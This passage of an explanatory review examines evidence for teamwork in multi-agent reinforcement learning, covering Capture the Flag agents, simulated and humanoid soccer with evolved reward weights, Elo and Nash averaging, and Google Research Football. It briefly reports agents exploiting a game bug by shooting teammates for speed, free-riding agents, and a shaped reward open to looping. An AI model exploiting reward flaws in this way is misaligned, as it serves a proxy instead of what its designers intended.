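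The agents weren't learning during these games, so they kept using the same routes after the testers had worked them out. The testers' success suggests that the tournament results understated human teamwork, because the participants had no chance to plan or talk. The size of this effect is unclear, since the testers were also professionals with hours of practice.

### Faster reactions and better aim

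The agents could also have won through quick, accurate tagging, with no help from teamwork. Jaderberg and colleagues measured how people and agents tagged opponents:

| Measure | People | FTW agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tag attempts that succeeded | 48% | 80% |
| Time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 559 ms | 258 ms |
| Time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 627 ms | 233 ms |
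| Share of tags made at long range | 17% | 0.5% |

The times are for opponents at close range. At long range people had the advantage, possibly because they saw a sharper picture and had finer controls.

To find out how much aim mattered, the researchers cancelled some of the agents' successful tags in games against mid-level bots. With accuracy reduced to 40%, below the human level, the agents still won 90% of these games, compared with 100% at their usual accuracy. At about human accuracy, they won more often than people did against the same bots, but their average lead in flags was similar. Better aim may therefore account for much of the 16-flag gap in the tournament, even if agents with human aim would still win more often.

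A similar test of speed was less informative because it never slowed the agents' successful tags to the 627 ms that people took. Slowing them to an average of 375 ms made no difference, and at 448 ms the agents' win rate fell to 85%.

In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues reported training agents that saw everything 267 ms late. Professional testers won 30% of their games against these agents, strong players 21% and intermediate players 12%. The agents made about as many tags as people did but picked up, captured and recovered more flags, so they didn't need more tags to win. This is stronger evidence than the tests that impaired a finished agent, because these agents had learned to play with the delay. Their remaining advantage may come from teamwork, but it may also come from finding their way through an unfamiliar maze faster than people can.

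Jaderberg and colleagues reported the 16-flag gap in 2018 for agents without this delay, though some press accounts describe the tournament as if its agents already had it.

### The survey

DeepMind also asked participants about the players they had met. Participants rated the agents "more collaborative" than the human players, according to a 2019 blog post by Jaderberg and colleagues. Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, reports instead that people preferred to play with AI teammates. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reports that most of the preferred teammates were machines.

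These are different findings, because someone might prefer a selfish partner who wins over a helpful one who loses. None of the three accounts gives the wording of the question, how many people answered or the scores, so it is unclear what the survey measured and how large the difference was.

Since participants didn't know which players were agents, their opinions about AI probably had little influence on their answers. A bigger problem is that the agents were much better players, and people may see good teamwork in any partner they win with. DeepMind could have avoided this by comparing ratings of equally skilled agents and people. The ban on communication also kept human teammates from using one of the main ways people collaborate. Czarnecki suggested to Lu that people liked the agents because they were more goal-directed and cooperative, but a player can be very goal-directed and still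 ignore its partner.

Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that the agents weren't really collaborating, because they only responded to events in the game and didn't send each other messages. By that standard, the people in the tournament weren't collaborating either. Jaderberg declined to define teamwork but gave an example. He said an agent will wait in the opponents' base for a flag to appear, which "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates".

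### Sorting two-second clips

Waiting in the opponents' base is one of the behaviours that Jaderberg and colleagues found by *clustering*, which means letting a program sort recordings of play into groups of similar clips:

1. For each kind of agent they analysed, they recorded 1,000 matches in which two copies of the agent played against two mid-level bots.
2. They cut the matches into clips of two seconds, or 30 steps, and described each step by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the teammate was visible and who had each flag.
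3. A neural network learned to compress each clip into 128 numbers from which it could approximately reconstruct the clip.
4. A statistical model used these numbers to sort the clips into 32 clusters.

The program grouped the clips without a list of tactics to look for, and the researchers interpreted the clusters afterwards. A name such as "home base defence" is therefore their reading of what the clips in a cluster have in common.

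Counting how often each cluster occurs gives a profile of how an agent plays. The human profile was closest to the agents' profile after 200,000 training games, shortly after they had overtaken the strong human participants. Over the remaining 250,000 games, the agents continued to improve and their play became less humanlike.

The agents began **waiting in the opponents' base** early in training. When a player captures a flag, it returns to the opponents' base, where a waiting teammate can take it at once. The New York Times reported that the agents also learned to run there when a teammate was about to make a capture. Jaderberg is right that this works only if the teammate completes the capture. But the waiting agent also earns its own reward for picking up a flag, and that reward had a large weight early in training, so a selfish agent could learn the same habit. Of the agents the researchers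 compared, only those with the two-speed memory learned it.

**Following a teammate who has the flag** became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. It's the best candidate for learned help, because the follower earns nothing unless its teammate completes the capture or the follower tags an opponent on the way. In the blog post, Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline to agents learning to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". That may be right, since two agents can do more in different places than in the same place. However, the recordings show games against mid-level bots, which the final agents almost always beat, so a carrier may have been safe without an escort. Recordings of the final agents playing each other would show whether they still escorted a teammate against stronger opponents. MIT Technology Review said following helped the agents win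 by letting them outnumber opponents at key moments, but the final agents seldom did it in the recorded games.

Defending the home base became more common again late in training. Jaderberg and colleagues link this to the agents' larger penalty for captures by the opposing team. But the reward for tagging also grew, and an agent that stays at home gets more chances to tag intruders, so its individual reward may be enough to keep it there. Changing one of these two reward weights in a trained agent and training it further would show which matters more.

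Conversely, play that looks selfish can help the team. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the agents discovered a bug in the game that gave a speed boost when one of them shot a teammate in the back.

### What the agents' memory contained

Jaderberg and colleagues used probes to learn what information an agent had about its teammate. Probes are simple statistical models that read facts from the agent's memory, much as OpenAI's decoders did. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 facts.

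During training, the probes could first detect facts about the agent's own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging and the teammate's situation. This may be partly because a teammate rarely has a flag early in training, so the agent has little to learn from watching its teammate.

The final memory held a lot of information about the flags. The probe scored 91% for the FTW agent when detecting whether both flags were lying away from their bases. It scored 70% for an agent that trained against copies of itself and was rewarded with Quake III's points. Guessing would score 50%.

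The researchers also found a single neuron that was active only when the teammate was holding the flag. Probes could already decode this information from the agent's memory after 45,000 games, but it was then spread over many neurons. The single neuron appeared after about 200,000 games. The researchers required such a neuron to be more than 97% accurate over the steps of 100 recorded matches.

An agent that tracks who has the flag can time its runs and decide when to stay at its base. But the screen displayed the flags' status, so the neuron may have been responding to that display rather than to anything the agent inferred from its teammate's movements. Jaderberg and colleagues also don't report switching the neuron off to see whether that changed how the agent played with its teammate.

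### Roles or changes of task

Role specialization means lasting differences in what teammates do. The clusters can't show these differences because each profile is an average over many matches between two copies of one agent and the bots. Suppose a profile shows an agent defending 30% of the time. That average could come from both teammates defending for 30% of every match, or from one defending for 60% and the other never defending. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the two teammates within each match, and Jaderberg and colleagues report no such comparison.

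The agents seem to change tasks during a match. In one example match, an agent follows its teammate, waits in the opponents' base and defends its own base at different times. We can't tell from one match how typical this is, but training with changing partners favours agents that can take whichever role is free.

The 30 agents in the population may still have differed from one another. IEEE Spectrum noted that each agent could specialize a little because it learned on its own, but that copying from stronger agents limited this. The published profiles compare stages of training, simpler agents and people, so they don't show whether some of the 30 defended more than others.

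In fetch, the test without opponents, the full agent scored higher than simpler agents, which the researchers credit partly to a way of coordinating in the maze that the simpler agents didn't learn. Two agents trained only on fetch did even better, with 44 flags per match to the full agent's 37. Their only reward was 1 point for picking up or capturing a flag. If each agent was rewarded only for the flags it took itself, as seems to be the case, then teammates can divide up a maze without any team reward.

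The only lasting difference between teammates that Jaderberg described was free riding. He told Lu that when DeepMind trained agents in fixed pairs, one could become "a freeloader and just sit in the corner and do nothing". The researchers responded by pairing agents at random and varying the maps. Random pairing should help because it lowers a free rider's own rating. But Jaderberg didn't say how often free riding occurred before or after, and the researchers made both changes, so it's uncertain how much of the improvement came from changing partners.

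## Two-a-side simulated soccer: from chasing the ball to passing

Soccer offers clearer evidence of teamwork than Capture the Flag because a pass is easier to count than an escort or a well-timed defence. Liu and colleagues trained their soccer agents much as DeepMind had trained its Capture the Flag agents, using PBT to adjust each agent's reward weights according to match results. The agents chased the ball at first, but by 80 billion steps of training they were making long passes to each other. Liu and colleagues argue that the agents' rewards also changed, coming to "align more with the team objective over time".

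### Four rewards

The internal reward has four parts, which Liu and colleagues call channels:

| Channel | What the agent receives | How often | Same for both teammates before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A reward when its team scores | At most once a match | Yes |
| Concede | A penalty when the other team scores | At most once a match | Yes |
| Speed towards the ball | The part of its own velocity that points at the ball, or zero if it is moving away | Every step | No |
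| Ball's speed towards goal | The part of the ball's velocity that points at the centre of the opponents' goal | Every step | Yes |

Liu and colleagues describe both of the frequent rewards as individual, but only the one for speed towards the ball is individual by definition. The other depends on the ball's velocity, so it is the same for both teammates, whichever of them kicked the ball. EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Locomotion*, which documents a version of the soccer game, describes the reward for a goal as shared by the team too.

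Each channel $j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$ and a discount factor $\gamma_j$ of its own, and the agent learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4}\alpha_j\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_j^{\,t}\,r_{j,t}\right]$$

where $r_{j,t}$ is the reward from channel $j$ at step $t$ and $H$ is the last step of the match. Unlike OpenAI's formula, this one contains no average over teammates. An agent's reward becomes less selfish only when speed towards the ball loses influence to the other three channels. The change that Liu and colleagues report is therefore a shift from a frequent personal reward to rare shared ones. Since every agent has its own weights, two teammates can also value the same goal differently.

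The frequent rewards can outweigh the rare ones. Agents act every 0.05 seconds, so a full match has 900 steps. A player that runs straight at the ball at 2 metres per second for five seconds collects a reward of 2 on each of 100 steps, or 200 in total. If a goal counts as 1 before weighting, and ignoring discounting, the run earns more than the goal unless the weight on approaching the ball is no more than 1/200 of the weight on goals. Running away from the ball carries no penalty, so a player could run back and forth and earn reward on every approach. Ng and colleagues' guarantee for shaped rewards rules out gains from this kind of loop, but it does not cover this reward.

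Separate discount factors help to keep frequent rewards from outweighing goals. If all channels shared a discount factor of 0.99, a goal twenty seconds away would keep only about 2% of its value. Raising the factor to 0.999 would increase that to 67%, but it would also make the total reward for running towards the ball all match about six times as large. With separate factors, an agent can take distant goals into account while counting only the next moment's reward for running towards the ball. Liu and colleagues add that this makes the agent's *critic* easier to train. The critic is a network that predicts how much future reward an action will bring, and in this version it makes a separate prediction for each channel.

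### Selection by match results

For each training match, a program drew four of the 32 agents at random and split them into two teams. Unlike DeepMind's program for Capture the Flag, it didn't match agents of similar skill. The result of the match then changed the players' Elo ratings.

An agent first became eligible for replacement after learning from 2 billion frames (steps of recorded play), and again after every further 400 million. PBT then compared it with one other agent, chosen at random, and replaced it if its expected win rate against that agent was below 0.47. This corresponds to a rating gap of

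$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.53}{0.47}\approx 21 \text{ points}$$

compared with 74 points in Capture the Flag. But the soccer ratings moved slowly. Liu and colleagues allowed a win over equal opponents to add only 0.05 points because luck plays a large part in these matches, so a 21-point gap between two agents takes a surplus of several hundred results. Over 80 billion frames, an agent came up for replacement just under 200 times at most.

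The replaced agent copied the stronger agent's entire network. Each of its other settings, including every reward weight and discount factor, had a 50% chance of being copied too and otherwise stayed the same, a kind of mixing biologists call *crossover*. Each setting then had a 10% chance of mutating by about 20%.

Crossover reduces the hitchhiking that makes the evolved weights in Capture the Flag hard to interpret, because only about half of the stronger agent's weights are copied along with its network, but a useless weight can still spread by luck. To find out which settings mattered, Liu and colleagues ran one experiment three times, reasoning that an unimportant setting would drift differently in each run. They name two settings as consistent, the critic's learning rate and the size of a bonus for varied actions, neither of which is a reward weight.

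### How the weights and discounts changed

The weight on speed towards the ball quickly fell relative to the other reward weights. PBT also selected a short horizon for this reward early on, once the agents had learned to move. The horizons for goals scored, goals conceded and the ball's speed towards goal grew longer during training.

The shorter horizon makes the shift away from personal reward larger than the change in weights alone. The discounted sum of a steady reward is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its value per step, so if PBT lowered the discount factor on the reward for running from 0.99 to 0.9, its total influence would fall to a tenth even if its weight stayed the same.

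The penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero early in training and grew again only near the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents learning to score first and to defend later.

We can compare this with what PBT was selecting for. A match ends at the first goal, and a draw counts as half a win in the ratings, so an agent's average score is

$$P(\text{win})+\tfrac12 P(\text{draw})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[P(\text{win})-P(\text{loss})\big]$$

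Ignoring discounting, an agent would maximize the team's real objective if it weighted scoring and conceding equally and gave no weight to the two frequent rewards. The agents' rewards did not approach this objective steadily, because they moved away from it when the conceding penalty fell towards zero, even though that penalty is itself a team reward. An agent without the penalty would accept almost any risk of conceding for a slightly better chance of scoring. Having no penalty may still suit beginners, because they can do little to prevent goals and the penalty mostly adds noise to their learning.

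Liu and colleagues published videos of matches next to bars showing how much future reward the critic predicts from each channel. Early in a match, the two frequent rewards, for running and kicking, make up most of the total. Once one team gains a clear advantage, the goal and concede channels dominate for all four players. The trained agents apparently still learned from the frequent rewards during ordinary play, but scoring and conceding mattered more when a team had a real chance to score.

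### Less chasing, more long passes

Liu and colleagues tracked several statistics of play over the course of training:

| Measure | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed towards the ball | Rises quickly | Falls gradually |
| Share of time that teammates are at least 5 m apart | Falls | Rises |
| Passes and interceptions of any length | Flat | Flat |
| Interceptions over more than 10 m | Flat | Flat |
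| Passes over more than 10 m | Much rarer than interceptions | As common as interceptions |

Early in training, teammates crowd the ball, as expected from the individual reward. Later, they use more of the 24-by-18-metre pitch, and long passes become common.

The statistics count a pass whenever two teammates kick the ball one after the other, even if the first was only clearing the ball and didn't aim at the second. After a long kick, any of the other three players can get to the ball, and two of them are opponents. If all three were equally likely to reach it, interceptions would be twice as common as passes. Equal numbers of passes and interceptions are therefore better than this crude baseline, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

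Long passes increased while the total number of passes stayed flat, so short passes must have decreased. Players would produce some of this change just by spreading out and kicking harder, without becoming more inclined to pass.

To find out whether agents took account of their teammates at all, Liu and colleagues altered what an agent observed. At each step, they replaced one part of its observation, such as the teammate's position, with ten other possible values and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over actions $a$ is

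$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,da$$

The effect of a player's or the ball's position is measured by comparing an agent's distribution of actions before and after that position is altered. The measure is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The ball's position affected the agents' choices most, and its effect peaked early. The effects of the other players' positions stayed level until about 5 billion steps and then grew, as the players spread out and ran less directly at the ball. Altering the teammate's position changed an agent's actions more than altering either opponent's, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to use a teammate before they learned to deal with their opponents.

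Because this test changes the agent's input, it shows that the teammate's position influenced the agent's choices, which OpenAI's decoders and DeepMind's probes could not show. It doesn't show that the influence was helpful, since a player that steered around its teammate to take the ball from it would also score highly. The comparison between teammate and opponents may also partly reflect the design of the network, which condenses players' encoded features into a maximum, a minimum and a mean. If it does this separately for the two teams, altering one of two opponents changes only part of the opponents' summary, while altering the only teammate changes all of the teammate's.

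### A passing test

Liu and colleagues also set up a situation in which passing is clearly a good idea. One player has the ball, both opponents stand in the middle of the pitch in front of it, and a teammate waits on the left or on the right. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each side with two snapshots of the same agent, and counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 steps, or five seconds. Liu and colleagues give these results:

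| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

The numbers are totals over 100 episodes, not success rates. One episode can contain several passes or interceptions, so the second row can add up to more than 100. With both sides combined, passes made up 14% of these events at 5 billion steps and 72% at 80 billion.

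According to Liu and colleagues, the early agent always tried to dribble past the opponents, wherever its teammate was, while the later agent tried to pass. In one episode they plot, the later agent passed to its teammate on the left and got the ball back, as in a one-two in human soccer. Their account of the early agent doesn't quite fit the 31 passes in the second row. If it always tried to dribble, those passes must have been loose balls that its teammate reached, and some of the later agent's passes may have been too.

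The change is still much too large to dismiss. The later agent made at least 56 passes whichever side its teammate was on, so it wasn't just kicking the ball in one direction. The test is therefore stronger evidence of passing than the statistics from ordinary matches.

The early agent's difference between left and right, 0 passes against 31, shows how much one agent's habits can affect the numbers. The other 31 agents might have scored quite differently. Liu and colleagues don't say who controlled the two opponents. If the opponents were copies of the same snapshot, their skill also changed between the tests.

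The test also doesn't isolate a willingness to pass. In the 75 billion steps between the snapshots, the agent also learned to kick accurately, and the teammate may have learned to move into a better position. In the videos, players often appear to anticipate a cross from the sideline and change direction to receive it. An early agent that acted only to help its team score might still have lost the ball because it couldn't yet hit a target.

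### Whether the evolved rewards caused the passing

Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract to show that automatically optimizing simple shaping rewards "can lead to long-horizon team behavior". The order of events fits this claim, since the reward for chasing the ball lost importance before the players spread out and long passes became common. But skill, opponents, learning settings and rewards were all changing in the same training run, so we can't identify the cause from the order alone.

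Liu and colleagues ran ablations by building up the system one component at a time. They held a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five of the versions, each trained for 50 billion steps. The last column follows from the Elo formula.

| Version | Elo | Expected score against the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with goal and concede rewards only | 898 | – |
| The same with the two frequent rewards | 956 | 58% |
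| The same with a critic that has a memory | 1,006 | 57% |
| The same with separate channels and discount factors | 1,069 | 59% |
| The same with a policy that has a memory | 1,071 | 50% |

In another comparison, the researchers added evolution to agents that had neither evolution nor the frequent rewards. Evolution began at 2 billion steps and quickly improved the agents. The frequent rewards helped most at the start, when agents that received them soon began to beat a team that moved at random.

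All these comparisons measure how well the teams did in matches. Liu and colleagues don't report passes, spacing or the passing test for a version without the frequent rewards or without evolution. They also don't describe a version that keeps the weights of the frequent rewards fixed, which would test their claim most directly. The benefit of evolution in the first comparison may have come from other settings, because PBT also adjusted learning rates and the bonus for varied actions. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, a 2021 successor with humanoid players, also used Elo to evaluate its ablation of shaping rewards.

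A convincing experiment would train one population with fixed reward weights and another with evolving ones, let PBT adjust everything else in both, and then compare equally skilled players from each on the passing test. If the two groups passed equally often, evolving the rewards would help agents win more matches but would not be the source of their teamwork.

An alternative explanation for the shift to passing is simply that the agents and their opponents became more skilled. The reward for a goal was shared from the beginning, so passing increased the expected total reward whenever it made a goal sufficiently more likely. Early in training, agents can't benefit from this because they can't aim or receive passes. As they improve, passing becomes possible, and better opponents make dribbling less likely to succeed. Agents might then learn to pass even if the reward for chasing the ball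 had a constant weight, as long as that weight was small enough.

The ablations do show that agents can become sensitive to where their teammate is while using a single discount factor for all rewards. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the teammate's position in a version without separate discount factors, since this measurement requires a policy without a memory.

Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021) came closer to testing the role of evolution. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, they trained agents on the same two-a-side game with a fixed reward and no PBT. A player earned reward for getting closer to the ball and for reaching it for the first time. After that, it also earned reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal and away from its own. The whole team received a large reward for scoring a goal and a large penalty for conceding one. The agents trained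 first alone, then one against one, then two against two. In the last two stages, they played against fixed agents from the stage before.

Long passes started out rarer than long interceptions and then caught up with them, as in Liu and colleagues' 2019 experiment, so evolving rewards are not necessary for that result. The other statistics differed from that experiment's. Speed towards the ball peaked early, dropped sharply, and then rose for the rest of training, and the version that passed more also ran towards the ball faster. Teams that spread out more did not pass more. Passing therefore also doesn't require the decline in ball chasing that accompanied it in 2019.

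The comparison is limited because Samtani and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and just under 40 million interactions, compared with at least 40 billion in the earlier work. Their team also had an easier task, because its opponents had learned in one-against-one matches and couldn't take account of each other. These opponents still completed some passes, which confirms that the statistic includes accidental ones, but the trained team completed more by the end. Samtani and colleagues judge their agents' coordination "not as explicit" as in the earlier work, and they didn't repeat the passing test. Evolving rewards may have contributed to the more deliberate passing in the earlier work, but neither group's experiments can confirm this.

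An agent got a new partner in every tournament match and had no direct way to tell who it was. Liu and colleagues gave the critic, which is used only for training, a memory so that it could infer from the other players' behaviour how good they were. This improved the team by 50 points. Giving the policy a memory as well, so that a player could adjust to its partner during a match, added 2 points. The players seem to have learned a style that suits most partners and to benefit little from adapting to a particular one.

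### Teams that beat each other in a circle

The match scores behind these ablations depend on which opponents the researchers chose. Liu and colleagues had no human players or scripted bots as a fixed standard, so they took ten teams from earlier training experiments and had them play a million matches. The results among three of these teams, A, B and C, were circular. According to the project page, A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A.

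A single rating can't represent such a circle. B had the highest Elo rating, 1,084, followed by C with 1,069, while A was fifth with 1,016. From these ratings, Liu and colleagues would have expected B to beat A in 62% of their matches (the standard formula gives about 60%), but B won only 40.3%.

Elo ratings also change if the tournament includes several copies of one team. Adding another copy of C would raise B's rating, because B does well against C, and lower A's. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed *Nash averaging* in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to solve this problem. In this method, two imaginary players each choose a team, or probabilities for choosing among the teams, and the player whose team does better wins. The method finds a Nash equilibrium, a choice of probabilities that no opponent can exploit, and weights the teams by these probabilities.

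The calculation is short for three teams in a circle. Suppose A beats B by an average margin of $a$, B beats C by $b$, and C beats A by $c$. The equilibrium weights are

$$w_A=\frac{b}{a+b+c},\qquad w_B=\frac{c}{a+b+c},\qquad w_C=\frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

With these weights, each of the three teams has an expected margin of zero against the mixture. If the margins were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 goals, A would get a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each. A second copy of C would share C's 25% without changing the weights of A and B.

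Nash averaging gave a positive weight to only A, B and C among the ten teams. If one team had beaten all the others, it would have received the entire weight. The weights are therefore firmer evidence of a circle than the percentages, which combine wins with draws. If more than 19.4% of the matches between A and B were draws, B won more matches than A did.

Liu and colleagues then scored every new version by this weighted goal difference against the three evaluation teams. The version with separate discount factors and a memory in both networks came first in the Elo tournament and learned fastest against the evaluation teams, but a version with a single discount factor eventually did better against them. Liu and colleagues conclude that their training population was less diverse than the evaluation teams. PBT used Elo within that population as its fitness measure, so it may have favoured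 reward weights that beat the current population but did less well against unfamiliar teams.

Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks when much more data is available, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). Similarly, seven of the ten teams here had no influence on the scores. The method also treats each team as a single player, so it can't show which of two teammates is the better partner. A later extension handles games with more players, but *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that adding copies can still change its ratings. Despite its faults, Elo is still widely used, including to compare language models, according to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026).

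It is uncertain how much these circles matter in two-a-side soccer. *NeuPL* (2022) describes a method that trains a series of policies in one network, each to beat the equilibrium mixture of the ones before it. If the game contained strong circles, a new policy would have to train against several earlier ones at once. In soccer, each policy trained mostly against the one just before it, much as in self-play, which suggests that stronger policies generally beat weaker ones whatever their style. A player without the ball also learned to block defenders so that its teammate could score. The players in Liu and colleagues' 2019 work could not have learned to block this way, because they moved straight through one another.

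## Later agents: humanoid football, full-team football and Honor of Kings

The players in DeepMind's 2019 soccer game were spheres that moved through one another. DeepMind later replaced them with simulated human bodies, which can fall, collide and shield the ball. It also changed the reward for running towards the ball so that only one player on each team could earn it at a time. DeepMind described this work in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in *Science Robotics* in August 2022.

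### Humanoid football

An agent has to set 56 joint positions every 0.03 seconds, so one that began with random movements would rarely even reach the ball. Learning to move from scratch can also produce odd habits. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes an earlier agent that learned to get through obstacle courses but moved in unnatural ways. DeepMind therefore trained the football players in three stages:

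1. Separate networks learned to imitate short pieces of motion recordings of human footballers, about 1 hour 45 minutes in all. The researchers merged these networks into one motor module, which turns a general intention into joint movements.
2. Single players practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the best player in each drill.
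3. Populations of 16 agents played two-a-side matches for 80 billion steps, or about six weeks. A penalty discouraged them from moving very differently from all four drill models.

The first two stages involve no teammates, so the players learned to run and kick without noise from anyone else's results. OpenAI had a similar aim when it started with a low team spirit. In the third stage, the players learned from four rewards:

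| Reward | Size | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal scored | +1 | Both teammates |
| Goal conceded | −1 | Both teammates |
| Speed towards the ball | The player's speed in that direction | Only the teammate closest to the ball |
| Ball's speed towards goal | The ball's speed in that direction | Both teammates |

PBT adjusted a weight and a discount factor for each reward, as in the 2019 game. The important change is in the third row. In 2019, a player could earn reward by running at a ball that its teammate already had. A humanoid earns nothing for this unless it overtakes its teammate and becomes the closest to the ball. The researchers describe their two frequent rewards as short-sighted and say that they don't directly encourage coordination. But the new rule already divides the work in a simple way, since it rewards only the player closest to the ball for going to it.

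DeepMind also built each team from two copies of one agent, whereas the 2019 agents had changing partners. In the earlier illustration, rare helpers couldn't spread because they mostly met selfish partners. When partners are copies, a helper always plays with another helper, so its team does better from the start. An agent that could only attack would do badly, because its partner would also only attack.

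The players may have learned to cooperate only with copies of themselves. DeepMind tested them against 13 other agents of varying skill and style, but reported no test with an unfamiliar teammate.

### How the humanoids shared the work

To measure whether teammates crowded the ball, the researchers defined division of labour as

$$1-\frac{\text{share of time both teammates are within 2 m of the ball}}{\text{share of time at least one of them is}}$$

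A value of 0 means that whenever one player is near the ball, so is the other. The value fell during the first day of training, as both players chased the ball. It then rose, and after 80 billion steps it was above 0.85, so when one player was near the ball, its teammate was also near it less than 15% of the time. The teammate often ran up the pitch instead.

The players crowded the ball at first even though only the closer one earned the chasing reward. They may have been racing to be the closest, or each may have had a better chance of a goal with the ball at its own feet because both passed badly. The new rule may still have helped them stop crowding later. DeepMind didn't train a population with the 2019 version of the reward, so we can't tell how much of the later division of labour came from the rule and how much from competition with better opponents.

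Other measures changed in the same direction:

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ball touches that were passes of at least 5 m | Low | 6% |
| Share of those passes that went 10 m or more | Under 20% after one day | About 40% |
| Effect of moving the ball on a player's actions, compared with moving its teammate | 40 times as large after five hours | Less than 5 times as large |
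| Score in a passing test (50% is chance) | Below 50% | 60% |

The definition of a pass was as loose as in 2019, so some of these passes were accidents. The researchers therefore used *off-ball scoring opportunity*, a measure from the analysis of human football. It multiplies the chance that the ball goes to a given place, the chance that the receiver can control it there, and the chance of scoring from there. Its value for passes of 15 metres or more rose considerably during training, though none of the four rewards depends on it directly. This is better evidence of useful positioning than distance between teammates, because a player can stay far from its teammates by standing in a corner.

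The passing test shows a weaker effect. The set-up is much like that of the 2019 test, but the results aren't comparable because this test scores the direction of the first forward kick rather than completed passes. A player earns a point for kicking to the teammate's side of the pitch, and half a point if it kicks backwards or an opponent reaches the ball first. A player that always kicked to the left would score 50%, so the score of 60% shows that the teammate's position had a small influence on the kick.

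The players' critics also predicted slightly more reward from goals when the ball was travelling towards the teammate's wing. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training, then rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 for both passer and receiver. Both players receive the reward for a goal, so the passer loses no reward if its teammate scores.

However, individual reward hadn't faded by the end. In one attack that the researchers plotted, the reward for running towards the ball made up most of the future reward that the critic predicted. The reward for the ball's speed towards goal contributed noticeably when the player kicked from its own half, and the reward for scoring contributed noticeably when it shot. If this attack is typical, the players learned to divide the work while most of their expected reward was still individual.

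The researchers also found that a simple classifier could identify the teammate closest to the ball more easily from a player's memory than from its raw observations. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* calls this knowledge arguably a prerequisite for dividing labour. But the chasing reward depends on who is closest, so an agent needs to know it just to predict its own reward.

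DeepMind trained three separate populations for each of four versions of the system. The standard version did best, and all three of its populations reached a similar level. Without the drill models, the players in two populations rolled along the floor, and those in the third fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. Another version received only the rewards for goals scored and conceded, both team rewards, and did very badly without individual reward in matches. Its players learned to score, but they moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall. Since they mostly had trouble controlling their bodies, the result is weak evidence about whether team reward alone can teach teamwork.

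The fourth version had two extra rewards meant to encourage coordination, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch. It played well but generally worse than the standard version. Most of its behaviour statistics were similar, but the ball's average speed towards the goal was about 30% lower. The researchers suggest that the rewards conflicted and that 16 agents were too few for PBT to adjust so many settings easily. Rewarding passes directly can also encourage pointless passes, whereas a shared reward for goals rewards a pass only if it helps the team to score.

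### Full-team football

Google Research Football is a simulated football game with passes, shots, tackles and offside. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity is Strength*, trained agents for its five-a-side and eleven-a-side versions at the Chinese games company NetEase. They set all the rewards by hand:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Scoring or conceding a goal | 1 or −1 |
| Winning or losing the match | 2 or −2 |
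| Gaining or losing possession | 0.2 or −0.2 |
| Ball going out of bounds | −0.001 |
| Holding the ball | 0.0003 |
| Secondary attack | 0.1 |
| Successful sliding tackle | 0.1 |

Each reward is either a team reward, which every player on the side receives, or an individual reward, which goes only to the player who completed the task. Nothing like team spirit (τ) redistributes reward between players afterwards. As in OpenAI's table, a team reward adds up to more across the side than an individual reward of the same size, eleven times as much in the eleven-a-side game.

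The smallest rewards can matter because players may collect them often. The discount factor was 0.9995, which gives a horizon of 2,000 steps. If a player received 0.0003 at every step while its side held the ball, the discounted total would approach 0.6, more than half the value of a goal.

Sun and colleagues kept their main agent's rewards constant throughout training. These rewards depended only on the most important events, such as wins, goals and changes of possession, because they thought that too many hand-made rewards would narrow the agent's range of strategies. They instead varied the rewards across other agents, called *explorers*, which served as practice opponents with different styles.

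To compare the styles, the researchers had four agents each play 100 matches against the same opponent:

| Agent | Difference from the main agent | How it played |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | – | Scored the most goals, without the most shots, passes or possession |
| First explorer | Extra reward for holding the ball | Had the most possession and passed least |
| Second explorer | Information about earlier moments added to its input | Shot and made short passes often, but made fewer long passes and scored less |
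| Third explorer | A learning algorithm that also rewards reaching unfamiliar situations | Did more of each kind of action, but scored less than the main agent |

The first explorer is the most informative about rewards. Sun and colleagues periodically replaced explorers of this type with a copy of the main agent, then trained the copy further with the explorer's settings, so its different style is unlikely to come from a different starting skill. The extra reward made keeping the ball valuable in itself, and every pass risks losing it. A small change to the rewards was apparently enough to make a capable team pass less.

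This comparison doesn't show what happens when players share more of the same rewards. Another explorer would have been more relevant to teamwork, because the researchers gave it the secondary attack reward to improve its passing. They left it out of the comparison of styles, so there is no evidence that the reward worked.

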